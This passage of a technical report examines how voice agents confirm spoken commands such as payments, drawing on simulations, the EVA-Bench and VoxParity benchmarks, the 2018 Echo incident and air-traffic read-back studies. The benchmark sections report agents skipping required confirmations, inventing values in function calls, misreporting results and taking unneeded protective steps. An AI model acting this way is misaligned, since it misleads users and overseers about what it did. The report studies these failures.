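The designer can also lower C, so that mistakes do less harm. In the example of 1,000 payments, suppose an undo button reduces C from 10 to 1. The loss from the 40 wrong payments then falls from 440 units to 80, even if the system asks no questions. The button also reduces the loss from errors that a checker has approved.

An undo button helps only if someone notices the error in time. If customers notice half of their wrong payments while they can still cancel, and the rest still cost 10, the average cost is 5.5 and the threshold is 0.95 rather than 0.85. A clear notification ("£50 sent to the plumber, tap to cancel") may therefore matter as much as the button. The notification is also a second check by the speaker, with its own detection rate.

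Holding a payment before releasing it gives the customer more time to notice a mistake. Even a wait of a second or two can help when people correct themselves mid-sentence. In a simulation by Latif and colleagues, a system that acted immediately used the uncorrected words in 38.6% of the high-risk requests that contained a correction. Waiting for the end of the utterance before high-risk actions cut this to 2.4% and added 0.44 seconds to the average delay. Waiting before every action gave the same 2.4% but added 1.08 seconds. Their general principle is to keep listening as long as the likely improvement in the decision outweighs the harm from the delay. They have not confirmed these results on recordings.

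A spending limit caps the loss from a misheard command that no one has confirmed. If a bank allows voice payments of up to £20 without approval, it will release a £15 payment but hold a £50 one. A small payment could still go to the wrong plumber, but the loss would be at most £20.

Horvitz recommends that a system do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. When LookOut could not tell which day a message meant, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user pick the day. A payment system could similarly draft a payment for the customer to send from the banking app. Horvitz also studied when to interrupt. LookOut's users spent longer on long messages before they wanted help, so the assistant waited longer before offering it. Better timing makes a question less disruptive (lower k) but does not reduce the harm from a mistake.

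### Tests in simulation

Latif and colleagues tested the cost rule on 200,000 simulated commands. Of these, 70% were for the system, 90% of the speakers had authority to give them, and the probability of hearing the content correctly depended on background noise. High-risk actions, with C = 10, made up 40% of the total, and the rest had C = 1. The utility in the last column is the average value per command after subtracting the costs of errors and questions.

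| Policy | Wrong actions | Commands that led to a question | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 58.7% | 0% | −2.28 |
| Ask if transcript confidence is below 0.8 | 14.0% | 65.5% | −0.19 |
| Same cut-offs on speaker, addressee and content for all actions | 1.4% | 58.9% | 0.43 |
| Cost rule | 0.8% | 62.0% | 0.46 |
| Same cut-offs, but always confirm high-risk actions | 0.8% | 65.6% | 0.47 |

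The policy based on transcript confidence asked more questions than the cost rule but still made over 17 times as many mistakes. It carried out 34.6% of the commands meant for someone else, because the system had often transcribed them accurately. The size of these differences depends on the simulation's assumptions, particularly the large share of speech not meant for the system, so the results do not predict error rates in a real product.

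### Tests on recorded audio

The same researchers then used WearVox, a set of smart-glasses recordings with 500 valid requests and 582 examples of side talk, meaning speech directed at someone else. They tuned the policies on 30% of the recordings and tested them on the rest. The model Qwen2-Audio proposed the actions, and each policy determined whether they were carried out. The tuned fuzzy gate in the table uses readable if-then rules about graded conditions, such as "the speaker probably matches", with cut-offs tuned on the recordings.

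| Policy | Side talk executed | Valid requests served, if every question succeeds | Recordings that led to a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 41.2% | 88.4% | 0% |
| Transcript confidence only | 36.5% | 79.0% | 24.7% |
| Best prompted model | 19.4% | 84.7% | 0% |
| Always confirm high-risk actions | 9.8% | 82.6% | 38.9% |
| Cost rule | 8.6% | 84.2% | 34.1% |
| Tuned fuzzy gate | 7.9% | 84.6% | 33.4% |

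Every policy that used an estimate of whether speech was meant for the system cut the share of side talk executed as commands from 41% to 7–10%, while serving 83–85% of valid requests. The service figures assume that every question succeeds, because the recordings contain no user answers. If one question in five fails, the tuned fuzzy gate serves 79.0% of valid requests. The gates also asked bystanders questions in 34–38% of the side-talk recordings. If each of those questions is as bad as a wrong low-risk action, the tuned fuzzy gate does no better overall than the best prompted model.

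The reduction in side talk is good evidence for checking whom the speaker is addressing, but weaker evidence about misheard amounts. WearVox has no separate sample of each wearer's voice, so the researchers set the speaker match to 1 throughout, and the main result concerns speech directed at other people. The result most relevant to the plumber comes from a test that removed risk information from the gate. Wrong high-risk actions on valid requests increased fivefold, and most of the extra errors were misrecognised numbers and names that the full gate had asked about.

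Training the model may work better for some of these failures. On another benchmark, which repeats a command in a different person's voice, the tuned fuzzy gate correctly stayed silent 65.8% of the time. Latif and colleagues cite a model trained for that task that did so 91.3% of the time. They suggest using such a model to supply one of the gate's probabilities, since the model alone cannot weigh the consequences of an action or ask for confirmation instead. They tested only open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial agents.

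### Fixed lists of risky actions

A company can instead list actions that always need approval, such as payments, messages and unlocking doors. In the main simulation, always confirming high-risk actions narrowly beat the cost rule. The two policies behaved almost identically because, with C = 10, the threshold for acting without asking is so high that fewer than 1% of high-risk requests reached it.

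The list lost its advantage to tuned gates when high-risk actions made up 10% or 20% of commands instead of 40%, or when a question cost 1 instead of 0.3. In these cases, the tuned fuzzy gate asked for confirmation on 35–45% of commands, down from 62%. Latif and colleagues expect tuned gates to gain more when costs vary by degree, which they could not test with only two risk classes.

In these tests, the policy used a list of actions that required confirmation, and it also checked the speaker and the addressee before carrying out low-risk actions. With the list alone, the system would ask before making payments, but speech from a television could make it play music or set alarms.

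Lists of actions that need confirmation are crude because the harm from an action depends on its details. Payments of £2 and £2,000 call the same function, but a list can set limits on the amount. Circumstances are harder to account for. "Turn off the lights" is harmless in a parked car and dangerous on a dark highway. Lynk & Co's remedy is roughly based on this distinction.

The main advantage of a list is that it needs no estimate of p, so a payment service can enforce it regardless of the voice model's confidence. Most products would probably do best with a short list for the worst actions and the cost rule for everything else.

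### Guessed costs and unreliable confidence

Nobody knows exactly what a wrong payment costs, and Latif and colleagues accept that designers can often describe costs only in phrases such as "hard to undo". A moderate error in estimating this cost adds little to the expected loss. If the true cost is 20 and the designer guesses 10, the threshold is 0.97 instead of 0.99. At p = 0.98 the system then acts when it should have asked, and the expected loss is 0.42 instead of 0.30. Guessing 1 when the true cost is 10 is much worse. At p = 0.90 the system then acts, and the expected loss is 1.10 instead of 0.30.

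Horvitz let users of LookOut state their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. He observed that anyone who sets a threshold directly has implicitly assumed some costs. An auditor can therefore use a product's threshold to work out the costs it assumes. If a bank acts without asking at p = 0.90, and G and k are 1 and 0.3, it is treating the loss from a wrong payment as only twice the gain from a right one. The bank may find that hard to defend to a customer who has lost £35. It also has a motive to underestimate C, because it sees the transactions that customers abandon when questioned, while the customer bears much of the loss from errors.

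The more serious objection is that the recogniser's confidence scores may be unreliable. Chow's rule does not need an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that a system with a threshold of 0.8 makes the same choice at 0.88 as at 0.96. But when a wrong action would do serious harm, the threshold is close to 1, and small errors in the score can change the decision. If a recogniser reports 0.98 for payments that are right only 90% of the time, a system with a threshold of 0.97 will send all of them without asking. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability estimates are very inaccurate.

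One remedy is to set thresholds from observed mistakes rather than from what the scores are supposed to mean. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that chooses the thresholds with the lowest total cost on a curve of the classifier's actual performance, and reports that it has beaten Chow's rule on real data. In Latif and colleagues' simulation of an overconfident recogniser, policies that ignored risk carried out wrong high-risk actions at a rate of about 7%, while the cost rule and the tuned gates that took account of risk stayed at or below 0.3%. But a gate that took account of risk using an expert's rules, without tuning on data, reached 7.4%, so including risk is not enough by itself.

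Tuning a confidence threshold works only for speakers and conditions that resemble the data used to tune it. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous inputs from novel ones, which differ so much from the training data that the model may be unreliable. For example, a recogniser may assign high confidence scores to wrong words when a customer has an accent that was rare in its training data. A system that detects unfamiliar speech should ask for confirmation regardless of the score.

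Confidence scores are hardest to calibrate for the actions where a mistake does the most harm. At C = 100, the threshold allows about three errors in 1,000 commands. To verify that commands scored 0.997 are right 99.7% of the time, a bank would need thousands of recordings of commands for the same kind of payment, with known correct answers and enough examples from each group of customers. Few banks will have them, so it is simpler to put those payments on the list and always ask.

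## Ways of asking for confirmation and how they fail

A bank that always asks for confirmation before a payment still has to choose how to ask. The form of the question affects how likely the customer is to notice a wrong amount, how long the exchange takes, and what happens if the customer says nothing.

### Six ways to ask about a payment

In each row of the table, the customer said "pay the plumber fifteen pounds" and the transcript reads "fifty".

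| Form | Example | What the customer must notice | What silence should mean | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "Pay fifty pounds, yes or no?" | The wrong amount | No payment | One extra exchange |
| Implicit | "Paying fifty pounds; from which account?" | The wrong amount, inside a question about something else | No payment | None if the amount is right |
| Choice | "Fifteen or fifty?" | Nothing, but they must give the amount again | No payment | One short exchange |
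| Repeat or spell | "Say the amount again, digit by digit" | Nothing, but they must give the amount again | The amount stays blank | One exchange, longer for names |
| Screen | "£50 to the plumber", with a Pay button | The wrong figure | No payment | A glance and a tap |
| Authenticated approval | The same screen, with a PIN or fingerprint | The wrong figure, while entering the PIN | No payment | A glance and the PIN |

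In every row, silence is safe only if the system is designed not to act without an answer. An app that sends the payment after a ten-second countdown treats silence as consent. The implicit form has a related weakness, because the app takes a customer's answer of "my current account" as approval of the £50, even though the answer doesn't mention the amount.

When the system asks the customer to choose between two amounts or repeat the amount, the customer has to supply it, so the safeguard does not depend on them noticing a mistake. But the system must first flag the amount as doubtful, and it may mishear "fifteen" again. Asking the customer to say "one-five" or "five-zero" avoids the second problem. A choice also needs a "neither" option, in case the customer said something else.

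In *EVA-Bench*, many cascades often failed to respond to short utterances and spelled content, which are the usual replies to a confirmation question. A spoken confirmation also takes time to ask and answer, and it adds another wait for the agent to reply. That wait was about a second for the fastest agents when they did not need to call a function, and two to five seconds for most cascades.

Showing the amount on a screen avoids most of this confusion, since "15" and "50" look less alike than they sound and the customer can reread the figure. A screen is little use to someone who is driving. A PIN or fingerprint helps show who approved the payment, but not whether they read the amount.

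### Explicit and implicit questions compared

The best direct comparison comes from Danieli and Gerbino's *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*, which reports 1993 tests of two versions of the dialogue software for a telephone service giving Italian train times. One version asked for a "yes" or "no" on each item. The other put what it had understood into its next question, such as "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Roma?" The first trial had 20 participants who had never used a computerised telephone service, and the second had 15 of the laboratory's staff. Each person made two calls with each version.

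| | Explicit, new users | Implicit, new users | Explicit, staff | Implicit, staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callers got the information they needed | 77.6% | 51.0% | 96.6% | 83.3% |
| Average turns per call | 20 | 11 | 21 | 11 |
| Average length of call | 5 min 15 s | 3 min 20 s | 5 min 9 s | 2 min 59 s |
| Share of turns spent on corrections | 10.0% | 27.0% | 9.5% | 15.0% |

Calls took much longer with the explicit version but succeeded more often. If callers rang again after each failure, new users would need about 6 minutes 46 seconds per successful enquiry with the explicit version and 6 minutes 32 seconds with the implicit one, so the implicit version would save them almost no time. It would save staff about a third of their time, cutting 5 minutes 20 seconds to 3 minutes 35 seconds. A caller can easily repeat a failed train enquiry, but a payment to the wrong person is harder to put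 right.

The two versions differed in other ways, so their results cannot be attributed to the form of the question alone. The explicit version also answered questions about fares and sleeping cars, which lengthened its calls, and it could ask callers to spell a name or say a single word. Word accuracy was only 52% in the first trial and 60% in the second. The gap between the two forms is probably smaller for speakers whom current recognisers transcribe well. But two strong recognisers recently had a word error rate of 38% on Nepali-accented English, close to the rate of about 40% in the second trial.

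An explicit question also works badly when it covers two items at once. In one of Danieli and Gerbino's examples, a caller wanted to go from Torino to Milano, but the system recognised "Trento" and asked whether the caller wanted to go from Trento to Milano. The caller's "no" did not show which city was wrong, and the system needed four more questions to settle both. A payment system that asks "Fifty pounds to Bob's Plumbing?" has the same problem unless it can use a fuller answer such as "no, fifteen".

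### Asking only about the doubtful words

A system can ask about only the words it probably got wrong, rather than confirming the whole command. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, added small error detectors to an existing recogniser. One detects words garbled by bad audio, another detects words that were clear but unfamiliar to the recogniser, and a third detects missing words. A language model uses their output to choose a question, such as asking the user to repeat a phrase somewhere quieter or to spell an unfamiliar name. The system can ask up to three rounds of questions.

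The table gives the word error rates. For comparison, a language model also corrected the recogniser's best guesses without asking the user.

| Speech | Original transcript | Corrected without asking | After up to three rounds of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial calls with added noise | 17.6% | 17.1% | 12.1% |
| Indian-accented English | 6.1% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| Podcasts, audiobooks and online video | 14.6% | not tested | 12.3% |
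| Clean, read news | 4.2% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Questions helped most with noisy or accented speech, where the right words were often missing from all the recogniser's guesses, so only the user could supply them. On clean, read speech, the questions did no better than automatic correction. In one dialogue printed in the paper, the word error rate falls from 41.0% to 2.4%, but that example was chosen to show the method succeeding. In another, the user spells out "D-U-N-Z-O" to correct the slang word "dunzo", and the system chooses "Zoe".

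These results somewhat overstate the method's benefit because the users were simulated. A language model that knew the intended sentence wrote the replies, and a clean synthetic voice spoke them. When Peng and colleagues gave the replies the original speakers' Indian accents, the final error rate rose from 4.7% to 5.2%, which removed about a third of the gain.

The larger limit is that the system never asks about an error it has not flagged. On clean financial calls, the detectors caught 58% of wrong words, compared with 24% for a confidence score that raised as many false alarms. On accented speech they caught only 39%. In each test on Indian-accented English, 266 utterances with errors received no flag and went through essentially unchanged. "Fifty" for "fifteen" could easily go unflagged too, since the recogniser may give it a high confidence score.

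If errors are independent, a word error rate of 12.1% after three rounds would still leave at least one mistake in about 73% of ten-word commands, down from 86%. Asking about doubtful words can improve the transcript, but the bank still needs to confirm the payment.

### How the question fails

Speech recognisers and people both tend to confuse words that sound alike. Suppose a customer in a noisy kitchen tells the phone to pay fifteen pounds, and it asks "Pay fifty pounds?" The customer expects "fifteen", hears something close to it, and says "yes". A spoken question is therefore probably least reliable for the errors a recogniser is most likely to make. The customer has a better chance of noticing the mistake if the phone says "fifty, five-zero" or shows the figure.

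People can miss a mistake because of what they expect to hear, even when the words differ plainly. Danieli's *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* describes a call to a later Italian train service. The caller said "from Pisa at eight", which the system understood as Pisa airport. It replied "From Pisa Aeroporto. Where are you going to?" and the caller answered "To Firenze", apparently without noticing the error. The question had directed the caller's attention to the destination. The caller corrected the station to Pisa Centrale only when the system asked directly about the whole journey. One call cannot show how often people miss such errors.

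The question may also fail to match the action. A language model often generates the spoken sentence and the function call separately. It might infer from an earlier invoice that the customer meant £15 and generate the question "Fifteen pounds to the plumber?", but leave 50 in the call. The customer would then approve the correct amount, but the plumber would be sent £50. Speech synthesis can introduce a similar mismatch. *EVA-Bench* scores the agent's audio for this reason, and the main errors were wrong or missing characters in items such as confirmation codes. These errors were uncommon, with average scores between 91% and nearly 100% across the 12 agents, but a caller cannot tell from context that one character of a code is wrong.

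Finally, the system can misunderstand the reply. Danieli found that Italian callers very often corrected the system without saying "no", by repeating what they had said, only louder. Asked whether they wanted to travel from Milano to Arona, they might answer "From Milano to Roma". In Italian, repetition usually signals agreement, and what distinguishes a correction is partly the stress, which a transcript leaves out.

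For the plumber payment, this could turn a refusal into an approval. The system asks "Pay fifty pounds?" and the customer objects, "Fifteen pounds." The recogniser repeats its mistake and writes "fifty pounds". Because the transcribed reply matches the question, the software sends the money.

Confirmation can also fail when the reply is transcribed correctly. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) describes a test call in which a shopper answers a warranty offer with a sarcastic "Oh absolutely, add that on". Of 27 voice systems that were also asked how the shopper sounded, 13 recognised the sarcasm, and all 13 started the sign-up anyway.

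Confirmation stops fewer errors when the system misreads replies. If customers object to a share d of wrong payments and the system takes a share f of those objections as consent, confirmation stops d(1 − f) of the wrong payments. For example, if customers object to 80% of wrong payments and the system misreads one objection in ten, confirmation stops 72%. The cost rule should then use 72% as the detection rate.

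### The Echo that heard "right"

The reply may also come from someone who isn't speaking to the device. In May 2018, a couple in Portland, Oregon, learned that their Amazon Echo had recorded a conversation at home and sent it to one of the husband's employees. Amazon told news organisations that the Echo had activated when it heard a word that resembled "Alexa", then interpreted the conversation that followed as a request to send a message. By Amazon's account, the device asked aloud who should receive the message, matched more of the conversation to a name in the contact list, asked whether that name was right, and took something else in the background as "right". The woman told the television station KIRO 7 that the device had not audibly warned her that it was about to send anything.

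Amazon described this chain of events as unlikely. It would be extremely unlikely if the mishearings were independent, but they all came from the same conversation. The couple kept talking, so the device could take whatever they said after each question as an answer, and "right" is common in conversation. The confirmation relied on the same microphone and speech recognition that had already failed, in a room where apparently nobody was listening for a question.

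Asking the couple to say "send the message to" followed by the name would have made an accidental approval less likely. Checking the voice would not have helped much, since the people talking owned the device. Requiring a tap on a phone would have helped more, because background conversation cannot trigger it. Checking the voice could help when a bystander says "yes" to someone else's payment, provided the system checks the reply as well as the original command.

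### What an approval should cover

A sound confirmation ties the customer's "yes" to one specific action:

1. The software fixes the details before it asks, including the payee's account, the amount, the currency and the account to pay from.
2. It builds the question from those stored details with a fixed template, so that a language model cannot describe a different payment.
3. It records the approval against those details. If anyone changes the amount or the payee, the approval lapses and the software asks again.
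4. The payment service holds the money until it receives that approval, and accepts the approval once.

An approval should work only once. Otherwise, if the agent loses its connection after sending the plumber £15 and tries again, it could pay twice on the customer's single "yes".

A confirmation covers only the details the customer had a chance to check, such as which of two plumbers will be paid. A spoken question listing every detail would be hard to follow, so payments with several important details are better confirmed on a screen.

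Implicit questions fit these rules poorly, because it is often unclear what the customer has approved. In an example from Danieli and Gerbino, the system asked when the caller wanted to leave "from Merano to Roma". The caller replied that they wanted to leave from Milano in the evening. The system corrected the departure city and treated Roma as confirmed because the caller had not objected to it. Roma happened to be right, but a customer who corrects the amount of a payment has not necessarily checked the payee.

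### Whether current agents ask when they should

*EVA-Bench* tests agents on 213 simulated calls about airline bookings, healthcare staff services and IT support, with five attempts at each. A language model judges whether the agent followed its instructions and kept to the facts. An agent commits a violation if it makes an irreversible change without the disclosure or confirmation that company policy requires, or if it goes ahead when the caller's request is ambiguous.

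Across the 12 agents, 43.5% of conversations received the lowest of three ratings, meaning at least one violation had a material effect. Besides skipping a required confirmation, these violations include inventing information, making up values in function calls and misreporting results, so the share of conversations with a skipped confirmation is probably much lower.

Completing a task correctly does not prove that the agent followed the right steps. GPT-Realtime-1.5 left the company's records in the correct state in 74% of attempts but scored only 0.36 out of 1 for faithfulness. A cascade built on GPT-5.4 completed 61% and scored 0.75. Agents that work directly from speech broke policy in more conversations than the others, by an average of 24.6 percentage points. Part of that gap may be because they finished more of their calls and so had more opportunities to break a rule.

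Mangla's benchmark, VoxParity, tests whether agents act differently when the words are routine but something else in the audio calls for caution. Each of its 183 scenarios has fixed wording, and most have at least two recordings that require different actions. In one recording, noise covers the name of a drug, and the agent should ask the caller to repeat it. In another, a caller who sounds like a child places a bet, and the agent should check the caller's age.

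In September 2026, Mangla ran 28 systems on these scenarios. When the audio warranted a protective step, the systems carried out the routine request instead 41% of the time. On ordinary calls, they took an unnecessary protective step 12% of the time. A cascade given only the transcript did worse on both counts, at 58% and 15%. About 20 volunteers also answered calls, knowing that the voice mattered but without having seen the companies' policies. They carried out the routine request on 18% of the calls that warranted a protective step and took an unnecessary protective step on 21% of ordinary calls.

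In one call, a customer agrees to have their electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. The rules required the company to put the disconnection on hold. The four leading systems all identified the monitor when asked about it, but three still scheduled the disconnection, so better audio recognition alone would not prevent this failure. Another confirmation question would not have helped either, because the customer had already said "yes".

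VoxParity provides less evidence on misheard amounts, because only seven of its scenarios hide a word behind noise, most of the speech is synthetic, and one researcher produced the benchmark. Its most useful result for designers comes from scenarios that did not state when the agent should act differently. When Mangla added a rule of the form "normally do X; if the caller sounds Y, do Z", correct actions rose by 17 percentage points in both models tested. The rules were unusually helpful because a language model had written them from the response each scenario required, whereas a company would have to anticipate the situations itself.

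## Read-back in air traffic control and hospitals

Air traffic controllers had to deal with misheard commands long before software developers did. They give instructions by radio, often over poor audio, and a wrong altitude can bring two aircraft dangerously close. As a safeguard, the pilot repeats the instruction so the controller can check it, which is called a read-back. Researchers have studied read-back failures since at least the early 1980s, and their work is the longest record of how well people check their own spoken commands.

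### How the loop works

When a controller tells a pilot to descend to 6,000 feet, the pilot repeats the altitude and the aircraft's call sign (its name on the radio), and the controller listens for any difference. If the pilot says "eight thousand", the controller should repeat the instruction and listen to the new answer. Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues, in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, call a wrong repetition a readback error. If the controller fails to correct it, they call it a hearback error.

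Read-back in air traffic control is self-confirmation, with the controller in the role of the bank customer who said "fifteen pounds" and the pilot in the role of the software. Unlike the software, the pilot doesn't wait for a "yes", but treats the controller's silence as approval and carries on.

The loop also gives controllers a chance to notice that they said the wrong thing, but they sometimes miss it. *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) analysed 386 reports from pilots and controllers to a US safety database. In 73 of them, the controller did not react when the pilot correctly repeated an instruction the controller had not meant to give, or announced a plan that should have worried the controller. People choose which incidents to report, so the counts don't measure how common such errors are.

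### What recordings from control towers show

Recordings of ordinary radio traffic are better for measuring how often the loop fails. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) examined about 49 hours of tape from ten US control towers. The tapes contained 8,444 substantive messages, such as clearances to land or instructions to change radio frequency. A former controller and two pilots reviewed them and found 19 wrong read-backs, of which controllers corrected 12 and missed seven.

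Both figures cover only the errors that pilots said aloud. Pilots read back the whole message in 28% of cases and part of it in 37%. Otherwise they mostly said something like "roger" or clicked the microphone. If a pilot misheard an instruction and answered "roger", the controller had nothing to correct, and the error would not appear among the 19. Of the messages that pilots repeated at least in part, they read back about one in 290 incorrectly.

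In one case, the controller told a pilot to turn to heading 135 and cleared the aircraft to take off from runway 12. The pilot read back "heading one two zero", apparently mixing the runway number into the heading. The controller missed the error and had to correct the aircraft's course later. Pilots also confused left and right runways with the same number, an error as small as mistaking "fifteen" for "fifty".

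Message length made little difference to the error rate in the towers. Cardosi counted the separate pieces of information in each message, and the error rate stayed below 1% at every length except eight pieces, where it was 1.8%. Messages with nine or more pieces had no errors. No length had more than four errors, so the rates could easily have been different on other tapes. Cardosi suggests that pilots could remember many long tower messages more easily than their length implies because the messages were predictable.

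Message length mattered more en route, where controllers handle aircraft between airports. In an earlier study of en route tapes that Cardosi summarises, messages with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the wrong read-backs. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) later analysed 51 hours of tape recorded at five US en route centres in 2006. It found that wrong read-backs became more common once a message covered two or more topics, such as an altitude and a speed.

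Prinzo and colleagues also found that about 67% of pilots' responses left something out, and another 4% substituted or transposed part of the message, usually while leaving something out as well. The 4% is well above the rate on the tower tapes, which may be partly because Prinzo and colleagues scored each digit of a radio frequency separately. They recommend that controllers cover no more than three topics in a message, give route clearances separately, and repeat place names, spelling them out if necessary.

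Pilots who were unsure what they had heard often asked for a repeat instead of risking a wrong read-back. The tower tapes contain 78 such requests, about four for every wrong read-back. Cardosi and colleagues advise pilots never to read back a guess in the hope that the controller will correct it. Likewise, a speech recogniser that is unsure of an amount should ask the user to repeat it rather than read back a guess.

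### How many wrong read-backs controllers catch

Jameel and Helmke (2023), of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), put the human detection rate at 40–60% in their April 2023 slides, *Lessons Learned from the Speech Recognition and Understanding project HAAWAII*. HAAWAII was a European research project on speech recognition for controllers. The slides compare this range with 82% for software but give no source for the range. An earlier slide uses the same 40–60% for errors that controllers miss.

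The likely origin is the project's 2022 paper, in which Helmke and colleagues cite two studies from the 1990s and write that controllers detect only 50% to 63% of readback errors. The 63% is the tower result, where controllers caught 12 of 19 errors. The 50% comes from Morrow, Lee and Rodvold's 1993 study of approach control, which guides aircraft near airports. Neither study supports the lower end of 40%.

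Cardosi and colleagues give a fuller set of rates from US tapes:

| Type of control | Wrong read-backs that controllers corrected |
|---|---|
| En route | 89% |
| Approach | 60% |
| Tower | 63% |
| Ground | 50% |
| Average | 66% |

The software's 82% comes from recordings of en route traffic over Iceland, so the most relevant comparison is with en route controllers, who did slightly better at 89%. Helmke and colleagues report that 22% of the readback errors in the software's test recordings went uncorrected. If controllers caught the rest, their rate was 78%, close to the software's.

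These rates are all imprecise. With 12 corrections out of 19, the true tower rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The tapes also record only the errors that controllers corrected. A controller may notice a slightly wrong speed and let it pass, so the true detection rate may be higher than the table shows. Trained controllers probably catch between half and nine-tenths of wrong read-backs, depending on the job.

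High workload is one reason controllers miss some read-back errors, and expectation is another. Over 99% of read-backs are correct, so controllers tend to hear what they expect. A controller who catches one error can still miss another. In one report that Cardosi and colleagues quote, a controller told a pilot to climb to 10,000 feet and to turn on leaving 3,000. The pilot read back 13 for the climb and 2 for the turn. The controllers caught the wrong turning altitude but missed the 13.

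### Checking read-backs with software

Software can compare the controller's instruction with the pilot's read-back and warn the controller when they differ. Helmke and colleagues convert each transcript into a structured command with a call sign, a type, a value and any conditions, and compare the commands rather than the words, because a pilot may correctly shorten "reduce one eight zero knots" to "one eighty". For each aircraft, the software tracks whether a read-back is due, correct, wrong or missing. It also has to allow for requests to repeat, questions from the pilot, and errors that the controller has already corrected.

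The researchers combined these rules with a neural network trained on artificial examples. When the rules flagged a read-back as wrong, the network confirmed or rejected the finding. They tested the combination in two ways.

In May 2022, six controllers from Isavia, Iceland's air navigation provider, acted out exchanges between controllers and pilots. Of 76 read-backs, 51 were deliberately wrong. According to the paper's abstract, the software detected 80% of the errors with a false alarm rate of 11%, at word error rates of 5% for controllers and 10% for pilots. The counts in the paper's results give slightly different rates, with 42 of 51 errors detected (82%) and six false alarms among 48 alarms (13%).

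The other test used 7.7 hours of real operations-room speech, recorded in 2020 and grouped into 2,200 exchanges. Human checkers identified 87 read-back errors, about half of them missing read-backs. The software caught 71 of these errors but also raised 145 false alarms, which works out to 28 alarms per hour of speech, 19 of them false.

The comparison between the tests depends on how "false alarm rate" is defined. Helmke and colleagues use it to mean the share of alarms that are false. The more familiar definition is the share of correct read-backs that set off an alarm.

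| Test | Share of exchanges with an error | Share of alarms that were false | Share of correct exchanges that set off an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted, 2022 | 51/76 = 67% | 6/48 = 13% | 6/25 = 24% |
| Real recordings, 2020 | 87/2,200 = 4% | 145/216 = 67% | 145/2,113 = 7% |

By their definition, the share of alarms that are false, the software seems far worse on real traffic, even though it wrongly flagged only 7% of correct exchanges instead of 24%. The biggest change was in the number of errors. With only 87 errors among 2,200 exchanges, even a small percentage of mistakes on correct read-backs produces more false alarms than genuine ones. A controller mostly cares how often an alarm is right (the flag precision), which was one in three on the real recordings.

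Better speech recognition would remove only some of the false alarms. The researchers also ran the rules, without the neural network, on transcripts and interpretations prepared by hand.

| What the rules worked from | Errors caught, of 87 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Human transcript and human interpretation | 84 | 19 |
| Human transcript, automatic interpretation | 82 | 113 |
| Automatic transcript and interpretation | 72 | 163 |

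Automatic interpretation added 94 false alarms even when every word was transcribed correctly, and speech recognition added another 50. In one instruction, the software missed the condition that the aircraft should pass a point called RAPAX at 08:38 or later, and it attached the pilot's mention of RAPAX to the climb instead. Software that checks spoken payments for a bank could make a similar mistake by attaching "after Friday" to the wrong part of the command.

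Some real read-back errors don't need an alarm either. A pilot who reads back the wrong radio frequency may correct the mistake without help, but reading back a left turn instead of a right turn may require immediate action. Helmke and colleagues therefore call for simulations with controllers to decide which errors the software should announce. According to Jameel and Helmke, the project connected a prototype to live audio and surveillance data in the Reykjavik operations room in June 2022.

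Newer systems use large language models. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a small classifier with a language model that sees examples of similar exchanges. The system flags a faulty read-back, explains the mismatch and suggests a correction. It classified 91.05% of exchanges correctly, including some of a kind absent from its training, and corrected 96.63% of the faulty read-backs. The exchanges were partly artificial. If the system were equally accurate on live traffic, it would misclassify about 90 of every 1,000 exchanges. If 2% of read-backs were wrong, those 1,000 exchanges would contain 20 real errors. If most of the 90 misclassifications were false alarms, controllers would again receive many more false warnings than true ones.

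Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, found that standard accuracy scores make language models look more reliable in air traffic control than they are. A model that understood "descend flight level 240" as 250 still scored 0.68 out of 1 on a weighted average of the parts it got right. It scored 0.02 on a stricter measure that prevents correct details from making up for a critical mistake, and this measure agreed more closely with controllers' judgements. The paper also includes 1,000 constructed read-backs for testing whether a model can judge how dangerous an error is. Since 700 of them are wrong by design, Chang and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate performance on live traffic.

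### Recognised commands in radar labels

DLR researchers have also had controllers check software's interpretation of their own words, as the bank customer does. After giving an instruction by radio, a controller normally also enters it in the radar label, the block of text beside the aircraft on the controller's screen. Kleinert, Helmke and colleagues note in *Reducing Controller Workload by Automatic Speech Recognition Assisted Radar Label Maintenance* that such electronic records give other systems useful information but tend to add to the controller's workload.

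In trials with the Austrian provider Austro Control, Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues compared having controllers enter every instruction into the radar labels by mouse with having a speech recogniser fill in the entries automatically. Ahrenhold, Helmke and Muehlhausen (2023) measured the effects on safety and human performance in *Validating Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Pre-Filling Radar Labels*. According to the paper's full title, pre-filling increased safety and reduced workload.

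The reduction in workload depends on the setting. In three related exercises with tower and ground controllers, the software recognised 65–91% of commands and slightly reduced a workload that was already low. The system accepted each entry automatically unless the controller changed it, so silence again counted as approval.

The comparison with manual entry is the most useful feature of these trials, because people also make mistakes with a mouse. Let e here be the share of commands that the software enters wrongly, d the controller's detection rate, and m the share that a controller working by hand enters wrongly or forgets. If controllers correct every error they detect and add any missing entries correctly, pre-filling leaves fewer wrong labels when

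e(1 − d) < m

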